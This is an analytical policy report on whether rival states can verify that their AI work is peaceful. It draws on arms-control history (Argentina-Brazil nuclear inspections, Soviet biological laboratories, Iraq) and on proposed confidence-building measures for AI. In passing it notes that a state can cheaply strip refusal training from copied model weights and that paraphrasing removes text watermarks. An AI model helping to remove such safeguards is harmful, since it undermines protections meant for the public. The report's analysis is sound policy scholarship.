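| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 episodes, both with agreements: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | 16 episodes, all with agreements, though victors imposed three of them on defeated powers: warships, aircraft, artillery and others |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not early firearms, hypersonic vehicles or rockets before 1970 | 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement: biological technology since 1953, but not cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones or space technology since 1970 |

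Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Inspectors there would need so much access that inspections would expose too much. The only agreement in that cell, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol. For widely used technologies that were easy to recognise, states mostly relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go.

States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections when a technology's civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart but the technology had few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but an inspector who visits it learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow that they were not building a bomb,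 giving it less reason to attack.

Changes in a technology can make its military and civilian uses easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze because Soviet space launches and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s nuclear missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and used well-known sites. US intelligence could distinguish them, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the growing difference between the rockets mattered independently of the satellites. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, something other than trust made a deal possible.

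The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than the name suggests. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology and post-1953 biological technology the same, as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. If chemical technology were included, two of the zone's six episodes would have produced agreements, one of them with intrusive inspections. Motor vehicles add little evidence, because there is no sign that anyone tried to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that technology is not the only influence on arms control. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

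### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a military purpose would lie deep in the software, so inspectors would need to see how a system works inside. AI will also have so many military and commercial uses that governments will fear revealing information about other forces and products. They expect both problems to persist even after states better understand what AI can do.

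The data set's rules would probably have excluded AI. They left out technologies that are only components of weapons or improvements to them, such as microprocessors and electricity, because states gain little from restraining these and the absence of agreements would prove little about dual use. AI is arguably more like electricity than a battleship. Its parts also score differently on the two properties.

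Tens of thousands of chips need buildings and power supplies that a satellite can find. But the same chip can train a translation model or a targeting model, so a state that counts another's chips learns how much AI work the other could do, but not whether that work is for weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses chips that could check and enforce rules about their own use, raises the speculative possibility of a chip that detects it is flying a military drone and locks itself. Civilian and military work may also share a data centre, with one site serving hospitals, banks and a defence ministry. An inspector there would learn about the work of all of them, unless the chips could report on it without exposing its contents.

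General-purpose models are the hardest kind of AI to classify as civilian or military by inspection. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers can fine-tune one base model, meaning train it a little further, for very different jobs across all industries, and concludes that possessing the technology does not predict how its owner will use it. A laboratory that trains a model on chemistry may never decide whether the model is civilian or military, because it does not have to. General models also have so many uses that any close inspection would reveal a great deal. Because they are both hard to classify and revealing to inspect, they fit the dead zone better than any other part of AI.

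If state A trains a model on classified data, such as weapons designs or intercepted messages, anyone who can see the data can tell that the model has a military purpose. State B can't see the data, because A keeps it on closed networks and couldn't show it without revealing secrets. B may still notice the contracts, the guarded data centre or the cleared staff, and could infer from these that A was doing military work, but not what kind. A hostile state can also avoid most of these signs by using a general model for as long as that is good enough. B's failure to find a model trained on classified data is therefore only weak evidence that A is peaceful, though finding one would be evidence of military activity.

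Fielded weapons are the easiest to recognise. A missile or a warship remains a weapon whatever software it runs, and B can count it as before. Drones are harder to recognise because many military models now look like civilian ones, which is why Vaynman and Volpe move drones into the dead zone from 2006. B also can't see how much a weapon's software decides. A missile that waits for a human order looks the same as one that chooses its own target. Shoker and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of autonomy. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement therefore concerns the feature of these weapons that is hardest to see. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special chips might someday confirm how a drone's software is configured, but calls this speculative.

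Digital technology can make peaceful conduct easier or harder to see. Scholars of nuclear proliferation have made this point about 3-D printing, which builds objects layer by layer from a digital file. Printers could help a weapons programme because one machine can make many different parts and designs can be emailed across borders. But some manufacturers already build in sensors that record what their printers do. If civilian nuclear suppliers connected these records, inspectors could learn what ordinary production looks like. A weapons programme would then either stand out or have to avoid the suppliers that keep such records.

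The computers that run AI can also record what they do, and a cloud company may already log a customer's computing use for billing. These records would help A reassure B only if A could not secretly edit them and they covered enough of A's computers for missing activity to be noticeable. Civilian records would also need interpreting. In one scenario from the nuclear literature, an inspector finds on a fuel company's computers a file for printing a plutonium sphere, and the company says the file is experimental and unrelated to weapons. A file of chemistry questions put to an AI model could be just as ambiguous.

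### The sceptic's argument

The case against reassurance is that no evidence about a state's present civilian use of AI can show what it intends, because general ability is enough for weapons work and turning it to weapons is fast, cheap and invisible. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a blunt version of this argument, calling civilian and military AI "completely inseparable" and limits on military AI alone "structurally impossible". It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where inspectors can measure whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond what a power station needs.

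General-purpose AI can do much military work. Shoker and colleagues list intelligence summaries, target selection, satellite image labelling and cyber operations among the tasks that language models can perform and that once needed purpose-built systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) disputes how much this proves. It argues that general benchmarks are a weak substitute for testing systems in use, that AI is a support function rather than a weapon, and that models may fail in the unfamiliar situations war produces. Models have improved greatly since it appeared, so its doubts about their ability are less convincing now. Its argument about testing holds up better, because a high score on science questions doesn't show that an army can rely on a model in combat. General ability is enough for staff work and probably for much cyber work, but it is only one part of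 what a missile requires.

The speed and cost of converting civilian AI to military use depend on what the state is converting. It can copy a model's weights to a military network in hours and cheaply remove the refusal training. An air force that wants the model to guide its aircraft saves the time needed to develop one, but still has to connect it to sensors and controls, test it, write rules for its use and train pilots.

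Large-scale conversion is also easier to detect than the sceptic claims. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence, expects a secret US project to be discovered because China could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Monitoring and leaks make a giant project harder to hide, but they don't help B find a small team using a copy of an existing model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly argues that in many cases governments may be satisfied that their intelligence services could find the relevant military sites, but that some dangerous applications may have no visible site. Procurement leaves traces too, as CSET found when it studied Chinese military AI contracts.

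Even if both premises were true, the sceptic's conclusion would need qualifying. The sceptic is right that B learns nothing about A's intentions when A provides AI to hospitals, since a hostile state would do the same. But although A can easily copy model weights, it needs chips to run each copy, and a chip that is answering patients' questions is not simulating warheads. If B could confirm that most of A's chips were busy with civilian work, it would learn something about how much weapons work A was doing at that moment, though A could reassign the chips the following week.

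The contrast with nuclear technology is also overstated. Vaynman and Volpe score nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, and US officials in the 1950s and 1960s complained that the early steps towards a bomb looked like a peaceful programme. Inspectors can tell the two apart today because governments gave them access to the plants and because they can measure uranium enrichment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to the real difference, which is that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and AI has no equivalent yet. The paper judges mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts, too immature to provide evidence that the whole field would accept. A better method could change this, so the obstacle is weaker than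 the impossibility that *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes.

### What an observer could watch for

An AI model contributes to different weapons at different points, though the sceptic treats weapons work as one thing. Sometimes B could ignore the model and watch for the steps that come after it.

Work on conventional weapons is the easiest kind to observe. An AI model may cut months from the design of a new missile, but engineers still have to build prototypes, launch them over test ranges and set up a factory. States have tracked such steps for decades with satellites, radar and spies. Coe and Vaynman found that states accepted this kind of monitoring when they limited battleships, which took years to build. To detect new missiles, ships and aircraft, B could largely monitor weapons work instead of AI ability. Software upgrades are harder to detect. An air force could install a better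 model in drones it already owns without building a new factory or airframe, and B might see the change only in an exercise or in combat.

After a model has given advice on a biological weapon, somebody still has to get the materials, grow the organism in a laboratory, make it survive outside one and test it. This work can be hard to identify because the equipment is ordinary, the quantities can be small, and a laboratory developing a vaccine may grow the same organism. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors discovered it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and great powers would not allow as much access. B could therefore monitor A's purchases, laboratories and tests as a partial check, but it would still have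 reason to worry about what A's models can do. If an AI model replaced scarce expertise, B would also have fewer specialists to keep track of.

A cyber operation may need no physical step after the attack is written, and the attacker can write it with the same model and computers used for ordinary software. Some operations leave earlier traces. An attack on unusual industrial machinery may require a copy of the machinery to practise on, and an intruder usually explores a network before damaging it. But the practice takes place on the attacker's premises, and the exploration looks like ordinary spying if the victim notices it at all. Coe and Vaynman contrast cyber weapons with warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels. For cyber operations, B has little to watch except AI ability itself, which developers measure by having models attack practice targets.

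When a technology falls in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to manage behaviour instead of limiting what others possess. A and B could agree not to attack each other's hospitals or power grids and then watch for attacks, without inspecting any laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that B could respond only after the damage was done. B would also have to know who was responsible, and Hugging Face learned who was behind its own break-in only when OpenAI came forward.

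## Has any state proved that its dual-use research was peaceful?

No government has yet had to show under inspection that its AI is peaceful, but several have tried to show that their uranium plants or biological laboratories were. Argentina and Brazil convinced first each other and then the rest of the world. Three other attempts fell short: Russia's opening of its biological laboratories in the 1990s, states' yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and Iraq's effort before the 2003 war to show that it had no banned weapons.

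### Argentina and Brazil

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Both governments said their programmes were peaceful, but they kept their most sensitive plants closed to international inspectors and refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Argentine ambassador Julio Carasales (1995) writes in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that they resented a treaty that let a few countries keep nuclear weapons and imposed strict controls on everyone else.

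In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) is the transcript of a conference where former Argentine and Brazilian officials reviewed declassified documents together. Participants recalled that Argentina had warned Brazil's president by personal letter before telling the world. A Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires then studied the plant's energy supply and, without entering the plant, concluded that it did not have enough power to run the compressors for enrichment on a significant scale.

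Some suspicion remained. In October 1985, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, a Brazilian military aircraft left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu twice. A month later the two civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, met for the first time. Argentina proposed mutual inspections, but Brazil agreed only to a working group. In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed deep shafts at an air force site at Cachimbo and reported they were for a nuclear test. Brazil told Argentina they were for nuclear waste. Argentine specialists doubted that the site suited waste, but they saw no sign that a test was near, and their government did not press the matter.

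They were right about the test, though some Brazilians had wanted one. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who had worked for Brazil's National Security Council, told the conference that an air force minister had proposed a "peaceful" nuclear explosion for March 1985, just before the return to civilian rule. The minister admitted in the same document that Brazil lacked the means to carry it out, and the president dismissed the idea as madness. So the answer to Argentina's question about what Brazil intended depended on which Brazilians prevailed.

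Sarney accepted an invitation to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987 and brought about a hundred people with him. That September he sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium too, before announcing it publicly. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney went to Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. Carasales calls these visits rather than inspections, because a president touring a plant cannot measure what its machines have produced. The visits showed that each government was willing to give up some secrecy. A government with a bomb programme would have had more to lose by this, but it could also have hidden the evidence before the visitors arrived.

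The visits reassured the two neighbours more than they reassured foreign observers, who tended to see the cooperation as a way to distract attention from programmes that were not peaceful. By 1990, Carasales writes, officials in both countries had understood that the rest of the world would want verification. In November that year their new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed to set up a common system for tracking nuclear material. In a July 1991 treaty, the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, reasoning that nobody could tell the devices from bombs.

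According to Carasales, Argentina and Brazil chose a joint agency because neither could accept inspectors who came only from its former rival, but both could accept a staff drawn from the two countries. Outsiders still worried that the two neighbours could run a superficial system or collude against a third country. An agreement in December 1991 therefore brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants worldwide.

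The inspectors could check for missing uranium because uranium can be weighed. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If it produces 152 kilograms of fuel enriched to 3%, the fuel contains about 4.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and the waste should contain the other 2.5. Inspectors weigh and sample both. If they find only 1.5 kilograms in the waste, the operator has to account for the missing kilogram.

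This kind of accounting can settle whether declared material was used peacefully. Neither country's capability was in dispute, since both had proudly announced it. The agreements covered all nuclear activities in Argentina and Brazil, which made the accounting more complete, but it could not reveal an undeclared plant. Whether the commitments would last depended mostly on politics. By the late 1980s the two countries were also integrating their economies, with protocols on nearly 30 subjects. Menem and Collor continued the nuclear cooperation, although many observers had asked whether it would outlast their predecessors.

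Argentina and Brazil were an easier case than most. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) presents their rivalry as political but never nuclear. Carasales adds that neither had ever started a weapons programme and that they had last fought each other in the 1820s. Both were also short of money for nuclear projects. Former officials may make the story sound smoother than it was, and Mallea and colleagues warn that the documents show more friction than the participants remembered. Even so, two states with little to fear from each other took about six years to go from a first presidential meeting to a working inspection system.

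### The visits to Russia's biological laboratories

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly continued its weapons programme. Slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, date the programme from 1928. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a Trilateral Statement meant to resolve the matter. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia certified it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing site. Russia also said it would halve the staff of its military biological projects and cut their funding by 30%.

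Russia promised unlimited access at any time to its non-military biological sites. Working groups were to arrange visits to military sites in Russia, Britain and the United States, provided that visitors respected confidential information. British and American officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, as the minister Tony Lloyd later told the UK Parliament, but they never got into the military laboratories.

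The three governments had agreed to look for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose. But a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, works equally well for a vaccine and for anthrax, so a visitor who examines only the tank can at most work out how much it could produce. Suppose a plant's operators say it makes animal vaccine, but its tanks could supply ten times as many animals as the country has. The extra capacity could be for a weapons programme or a wartime reserve, or a planner may have ordered too much. Even if the tanks match the need for vaccine, the plant may have made something else last year. A clean sample shows only that the operators are not growing a pathogen now or have scrubbed the tank well.

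Visitors can learn more from paperwork. UN inspectors who faced the same problem in Iraq asked for original budgets, import records, the employment histories of certain staff and the logbooks of important equipment. Making a false account of a plant agree with all of these is harder than making a room look innocent. But the Russian hosts had little reason to hand over such papers, because they concerned a programme that many managers would not admit had existed.

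David Franz, an American who took part, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the leaders of many institutes would not concede that they had made biological weapons, while the visitors were "trying to force them to admit" it. He thinks a larger group of scientists talking about the science would have done better. In October 1994 he was in Moscow while the two sides negotiated how many laboratories each could visit in exchange for opening one of its own, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. Because they were trading access, each side had reason to ask for more and offer less. The visits settled none of the four claims about Russia's current work. Moscow had admitted that the programme existed, but visitors could not establish whether it had ended at the sites they saw, let alone at the others.

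### Declarations that nobody checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a simpler system since 1987. Each year they are supposed to submit forms describing matters such as their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. No inspectors check the forms, and a state can keep its own from the public.

Participation has grown but is far from complete. CBW Events (2025), which follows the convention's meetings, counted 106 declarations for 2023 and 113 for 2024, about six in ten of the convention's 189 parties. By August 2025 it had counted 101 for that year. CBW Events suggests that some states may not take part because it is unclear what the declarations achieve.

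Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the declarations a promising tool but find that several weaknesses have limited it. Too few states take part, readers doubt that the forms are complete and accurate, hardly anyone analyses them, and many are not public. These problems reinforce one another, because a state that expects nobody to read its form has little reason to fill it in carefully, and careless forms make readers less likely to trust later ones.

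The declarations are also not a separating signal. The Soviet Union was running its weapons programme when they began, so a hostile state can take part. About four in ten parties send nothing, and most of these are probably short of staff rather than hiding weapons. Whether a state submits a form is therefore weak evidence of its intentions.

The declarations can still be useful to a state that already has other information, because an analyst may later find that a satellite image or a defector's account contradicts a false one. On their own, they do little. Governments have tried to add ways to check them. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the measures under discussion, half a century after the convention took force.

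### Iraq and the problem of proving a negative

After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected until December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections on 27 November 2002, less than four months before the American-led invasion. By then Iraq claimed that it had no banned weapons and had done no banned work since the inspectors left in 1998.

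Much of the difficulty came from the summer of 1991, when, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq said it had secretly destroyed weapons, chemical and biological agents and missile parts without UN witnesses. Iraq said most of the documents were gone too. Inspectors then had to estimate how much Iraq had made, subtract what it had used and what they had destroyed themselves, and decide whether Iraq had really destroyed the rest. Any uncertainty about how much Iraq had made therefore left open the possibility of a hidden stockpile.

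Iraq had also lied about its biological weapons. It built a plant at Al Hakam in two years, produced more than 27,000 litres of agent there, and presented the plant to inspectors as civilian from 1991 to 1995. Coe and Vaynman credit the discovery of the programme to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in August 1995, but UNMOVIC's chronology suggests that the inspectors deserve more of the credit. They had overwhelming evidence by early 1995, and on 1 July Iraq admitted producing agents, though it insisted that month that it had never put them into weapons. After the defection, Iraq disclosed much more and handed over boxes of documents from the son-in-law's chicken farm.

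By 2003 UNMOVIC had grouped about a hundred unresolved issues into 29 clusters. It had no stocks or production plants to start from and had to "verify the absence" of banned activity, with the burden on Iraq to supply the evidence. Several governments had told it of germ factories mounted on lorries. Its inspectors found none, but Iraq had thousands of lorries and could have dismantled such a factory before the inspections began. The inspectors also found no underground site of interest, but noted that they might have missed a hidden entrance. When they asked for the names of people who had worked on chemical weapons, Iraq listed fewer than 132, although UNMOVIC had records of more than 325 at a single establishment.

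The inspectors asked for employment records, the names of foreign suppliers, private interviews and a system of road and rail checkpoints. UNMOVIC conceded that even these measures might not produce full certainty. The Congressional Research Service (2003) summarised UNMOVIC's reports that winter as finding good cooperation on process but little substantive evidence of disarmament. On 7 March Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that finishing would take months, not years.

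The nuclear inspectors in Iraq had reached a firmer view. The IAEA (2003) reported that it had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues there as of December 1998. According to the United Nations' record, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council after three months of new inspections that it had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

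A search that found nothing was stronger evidence against a hidden nuclear programme than against a hidden biological one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden nuclear programme, and a search would find it 90% of the time if it existed. When the search finds nothing, the estimate drops to about 9%. Biological work needs less space and equipment, so suppose a search would find it only 30% of the time. Starting from the same 50%, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 41%. Nine independent searches of that quality would bring it below 5%, but repeated searches are rarely independent. If the first team missed a lorry because it had no checkpoints, a second team without checkpoints will probably miss it too.

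The invasion began within two weeks of Blix's and ElBaradei's briefing. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with free access to the country, then searched for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that it had found no militarily significant stockpiles of banned weapons and no evidence of the germ lorries. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, chiefly because he feared Iran.

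Iraq's central claim in 2003 was true, but Iraq could not prove it. Iraq was not fully in compliance, since UNMOVIC had found that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, over the limit. Iraq had begun destroying the missiles on 1 March. The inspectors settled that question of capability by measuring a flight. They came close to settling completeness for nuclear weapons, but for biological and chemical weapons only the conquest of the country settled it. Permanence remained an open question throughout, and the Survey Group's findings on it gave Iraq's critics some support.

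### What separated success from failure, and how far it holds for AI

| | Countable material | Reciprocal access | Improved relations | Record outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the 1990s |
| Russia's biological laboratories | No | Promised, then disputed | In part | Very little |
| Biological declarations | No | On paper | Not required | No |
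| Iraq: chemical and biological | In part, but destroyed unseen | No | No | Incomplete |
| Iraq: nuclear | Yes | No | No | Mostly |

Argentina and Brazil met every condition in the table, so their case cannot show which one mattered most. Iraq is more helpful because inspectors were examining the same distrusted government's nuclear and biological work at the same time. They closed the nuclear file by 1998 but could not close the biological one. Relations with Washington were equally bad in both fields, and nobody offered Iraq reciprocity in either, so the difference probably came from the material and the records. But the evidence that satisfied the IAEA did not convince Washington, the government that mattered most, or stop the war.

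AI only partly meets the condition of countable material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Chips are physical too, so a state could let a rival count them. But counting would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there, whereas diverting a kilogram of uranium leaves the accounts a kilogram short.

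Limits on electricity would also be less reassuring for AI than they were at Pilcaniyeu. The Brazilian diplomat could calm his government because the plant had too little power for the dangerous activity. The largest civilian AI data centres have far more computing power than many military uses of a finished model would need. An observer who measures their power supply can estimate how large a new model the owner could train, which could matter a good deal if the fear is of the next generation of models rather than the present one.

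The United States and China could agree to reciprocal visits, since each has laboratories that the other would like to see. But governments owned the enrichment plants in Argentina and Brazil, so the presidents could invite each other in, whereas private American companies would have to open their buildings to a foreign competitor's government. The talks might plausibly resemble Moscow's bargaining over numbers of laboratories. A joint inspectorate modeled on ABACC might ease the objection to admitting only a rival's officials, though half the staff would still come from the rival.

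Good political relations are the condition that AI meets least well. Carasales thought it highly improbable that two states would come to trust each other in the nuclear field while nearly everything else pointed to conflict. Washington and Beijing compete over trade, technology and military power, and a channel for AI incidents changes little of that. The missile treaty shows that rivals can accept inspection, but those inspections covered missiles, not dual-use research, and relations had already begun to improve. AI also changes faster. Six years from a first meeting to inspections was quick for uranium enrichment, which changed slowly, but several generations of AI models would come and go in that time.

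AI could leave better records than any of the four cases, because computers can log their work as they do it. Iraq destroyed its weapons in private and could not reconstruct the evidence afterwards. A state that secretly trained a dangerous model and later deleted it would have the same problem, and would be worse off in one respect, because a single surviving copy would undo the deletion. To be believed, it would need records made during training and witnesses to the deletion, both arranged before anyone accused it.

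## Which confidence-building measures exist for AI?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are less demanding than the inspections in Argentina, Brazil, Russia and Iraq, which tried to establish facts about secretive programmes. Often, states only have to tell each other certain things in time. Most proposed CBMs for AI borrow from measures that European and North American states worked out during the Cold War.

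### From Helsinki to Vienna

Governments in Cold War Europe feared a surprise attack, and an army gathering tens of thousands of soldiers for an exercise could look like one preparing to invade. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information, announce major military activities and let others observe them, as Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They added verification at Stockholm in 1986. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of military data, and later versions tightened the rules.

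| Agreement | Exercises a state must announce | Notice | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers, if the host invites them |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Observers at larger exercises; a yearly quota of inspections that the host cannot refuse |
| Vienna Document, since 1992 | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | The same, plus visits to check the yearly data |

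Requiring notice made unannounced exercises alarming, though a notice did not prove that an exercise was harmless. If state B found 30,000 of state A's soldiers near its border and had received no notice, it knew that A had broken a rule, and B might still have time to prepare. This comes close to Brundage's condition that a change of plan should be visible early enough for others to act.

Under the Vienna Document, a government that orders an exercise without warning its own troops, known as a snap exercise, has to notify other states only when the exercise begins. Russia used this exception in February 2014, when it put about 150,000 troops on a snap exercise, some of them near Ukraine, while its forces were taking over Crimea. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity. Russia did not answer, and it invaded within two weeks. Its silence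 was still informative, since a government with an innocent explanation had every reason to give it. By 2023 Russia had stopped sending its yearly data, so the regime no longer works between the states that most need it.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be advance notice of large training runs, with a threshold measured in compute instead of soldiers. This would leave a larger loophole than the one for snap exercises, because a state could adapt an existing model to military work with too little compute to cross the threshold. Neither of the two best-known lists of AI measures includes such a notice.

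### Six measures from a laboratory workshop

The first list came from a 2023 workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, attended by staff from other AI companies and from think tanks. The proceedings (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which have the same title as the UNIDIR report, describe six measures and the limits of each.

**Crisis hotlines.** Rivals could use a hotline to explain who or what caused a military incident and to make clear which acts they would not tolerate. Such a call concerns one event, so it does not support any of the four claims about capability, use, completeness and permanence. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, China's military refused a hotline call from the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher's explanation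 was that Chinese officials try to avoid blame for a mistake and do not want to be the person who reports it to their superiors.

**Incident sharing.** Airlines and hospitals already report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The participants suggested a similar database for security incidents involving AI models. The reports would give evidence of capability by describing what the models had done. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident or why anyone would report one, but they distinguished large-scale misuse of a model from the discovery of a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent. Reporting a dangerous new ability might help a rival more than it reassures them.

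**System cards.** These documents describe a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour. They also concern capability, and a company can publish them without giving anyone access to the model, so readers have trouble checking them. The cards often describe the model before its developer added safeguards, while the public can use only the later version. Shoker and colleagues point out that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what the earlier version can do.

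**Provenance records and watermarks**, which are hidden marks, show where an image, recording or text came from. They are meant to stop a forgery from setting off a crisis. In March 2022, for example, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A watermark gives limited evidence of how a model is used, because it can link content to the model that made it, but weapons work leaves no such content in public. Paraphrasing can remove watermarks from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some of them from pictures. A forger can also add a watermark to genuine content to try to make a rival look responsible for something it never made.

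**Joint red teaming and table-top exercises.** If B's experts test A's model, they get better evidence of its capabilities than a system card gives them, although A still chooses which model they test. In a table-top exercise, officials act out an imagined crisis. This gives no evidence for any of the four claims, but each side learns the other's emergency procedures. NATO's cyber defence centre holds a yearly exercise called Locked Shields, in which more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in 2022. Rival states find even simulations hard to organise.

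**Sharing datasets and evaluations.** Laboratories can exchange sets of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, along with tests of whether it does. These tests help assess what ordinary users can get from a model, but they are of little use for assessing what a state could do with it, because a state can remove the refusals from its own copy. US arms export rules also restrict sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many laboratories test their models only on information the rules do not cover.

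Companies could start most of these measures without waiting for governments. Shoker and colleagues also see an advantage in safety research being partly separate from performance research, because rivals can share the first without sharing the second. The participants were less sure why a government would join. They thought access to shared data might attract some countries but would probably not be enough for the United States or China, which have plenty of their own.

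### What governments said they would accept

UNIDIR's list is meant for states. In late May 2024, UNIDIR brought together delegates from every UN regional group and asked them to score ten options from 1 to 4 on acceptability (political feasibility) and on impact (the positive effect they expected). Where an option had two versions, the table gives both scores in order.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact | Claim it bears on |
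|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies: commit to writing one; share advice | 3.7; 3.6 | 3.3; 3.2 | Use, as a statement of policy |
| Common safety standards: expert exchanges; a new international forum | 3.1; 2.8 | 3.3; 3.1 | None directly |
| Legal reviews of AI weapons: publish the method; fund training | 3.0; 3.3 | 3.3; 3.4 | None, since the weapons are acknowledged |
| Talks between armed forces: on escalation; on uses other than weapons | 3.4; 3.3 | 3.5; 3.4 | None directly |
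| Civilian safety research: fund it at home; exchanges between scientists | 3.3; 3.5 | 2.8; 3.2 | None directly |
| Agreed principles and limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | Use, and permanence if states keep to them |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | Use, in part |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 | Capability, indirectly |
| Preventing misuse and proliferation: national controls; international meetings | 3.3; 3.5 | 3.3; 3.4 | Use, mostly by third parties |
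| A UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 | None directly |

None of these options, and none of the workshop's six, is designed to show that a state's declarations are complete. The Vienna Document partly did this for armies, through yearly data and visits to check them. An AI equivalent would be a declared list of large data centres or the most capable models, with some way to look for omissions.

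The delegates found national strategies the easiest measure to accept. Puscas suggests that one reason is that governments risk little politically by adopting them, which is also why they reassure so little. The delegates expected the most from agreed limits on particular uses, but scored them lower for acceptability, perhaps because signing a declaration commits a government to something. Talks between armed forces scored well for both acceptability and expected effect.

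These scores are weak evidence. They cover only the states that attended, most of the averages lie within half a point of one another, and Puscas calls the results illustrative. The "impact" scores also reflect delegates' predictions of any positive effect, not only of reassuring a rival.

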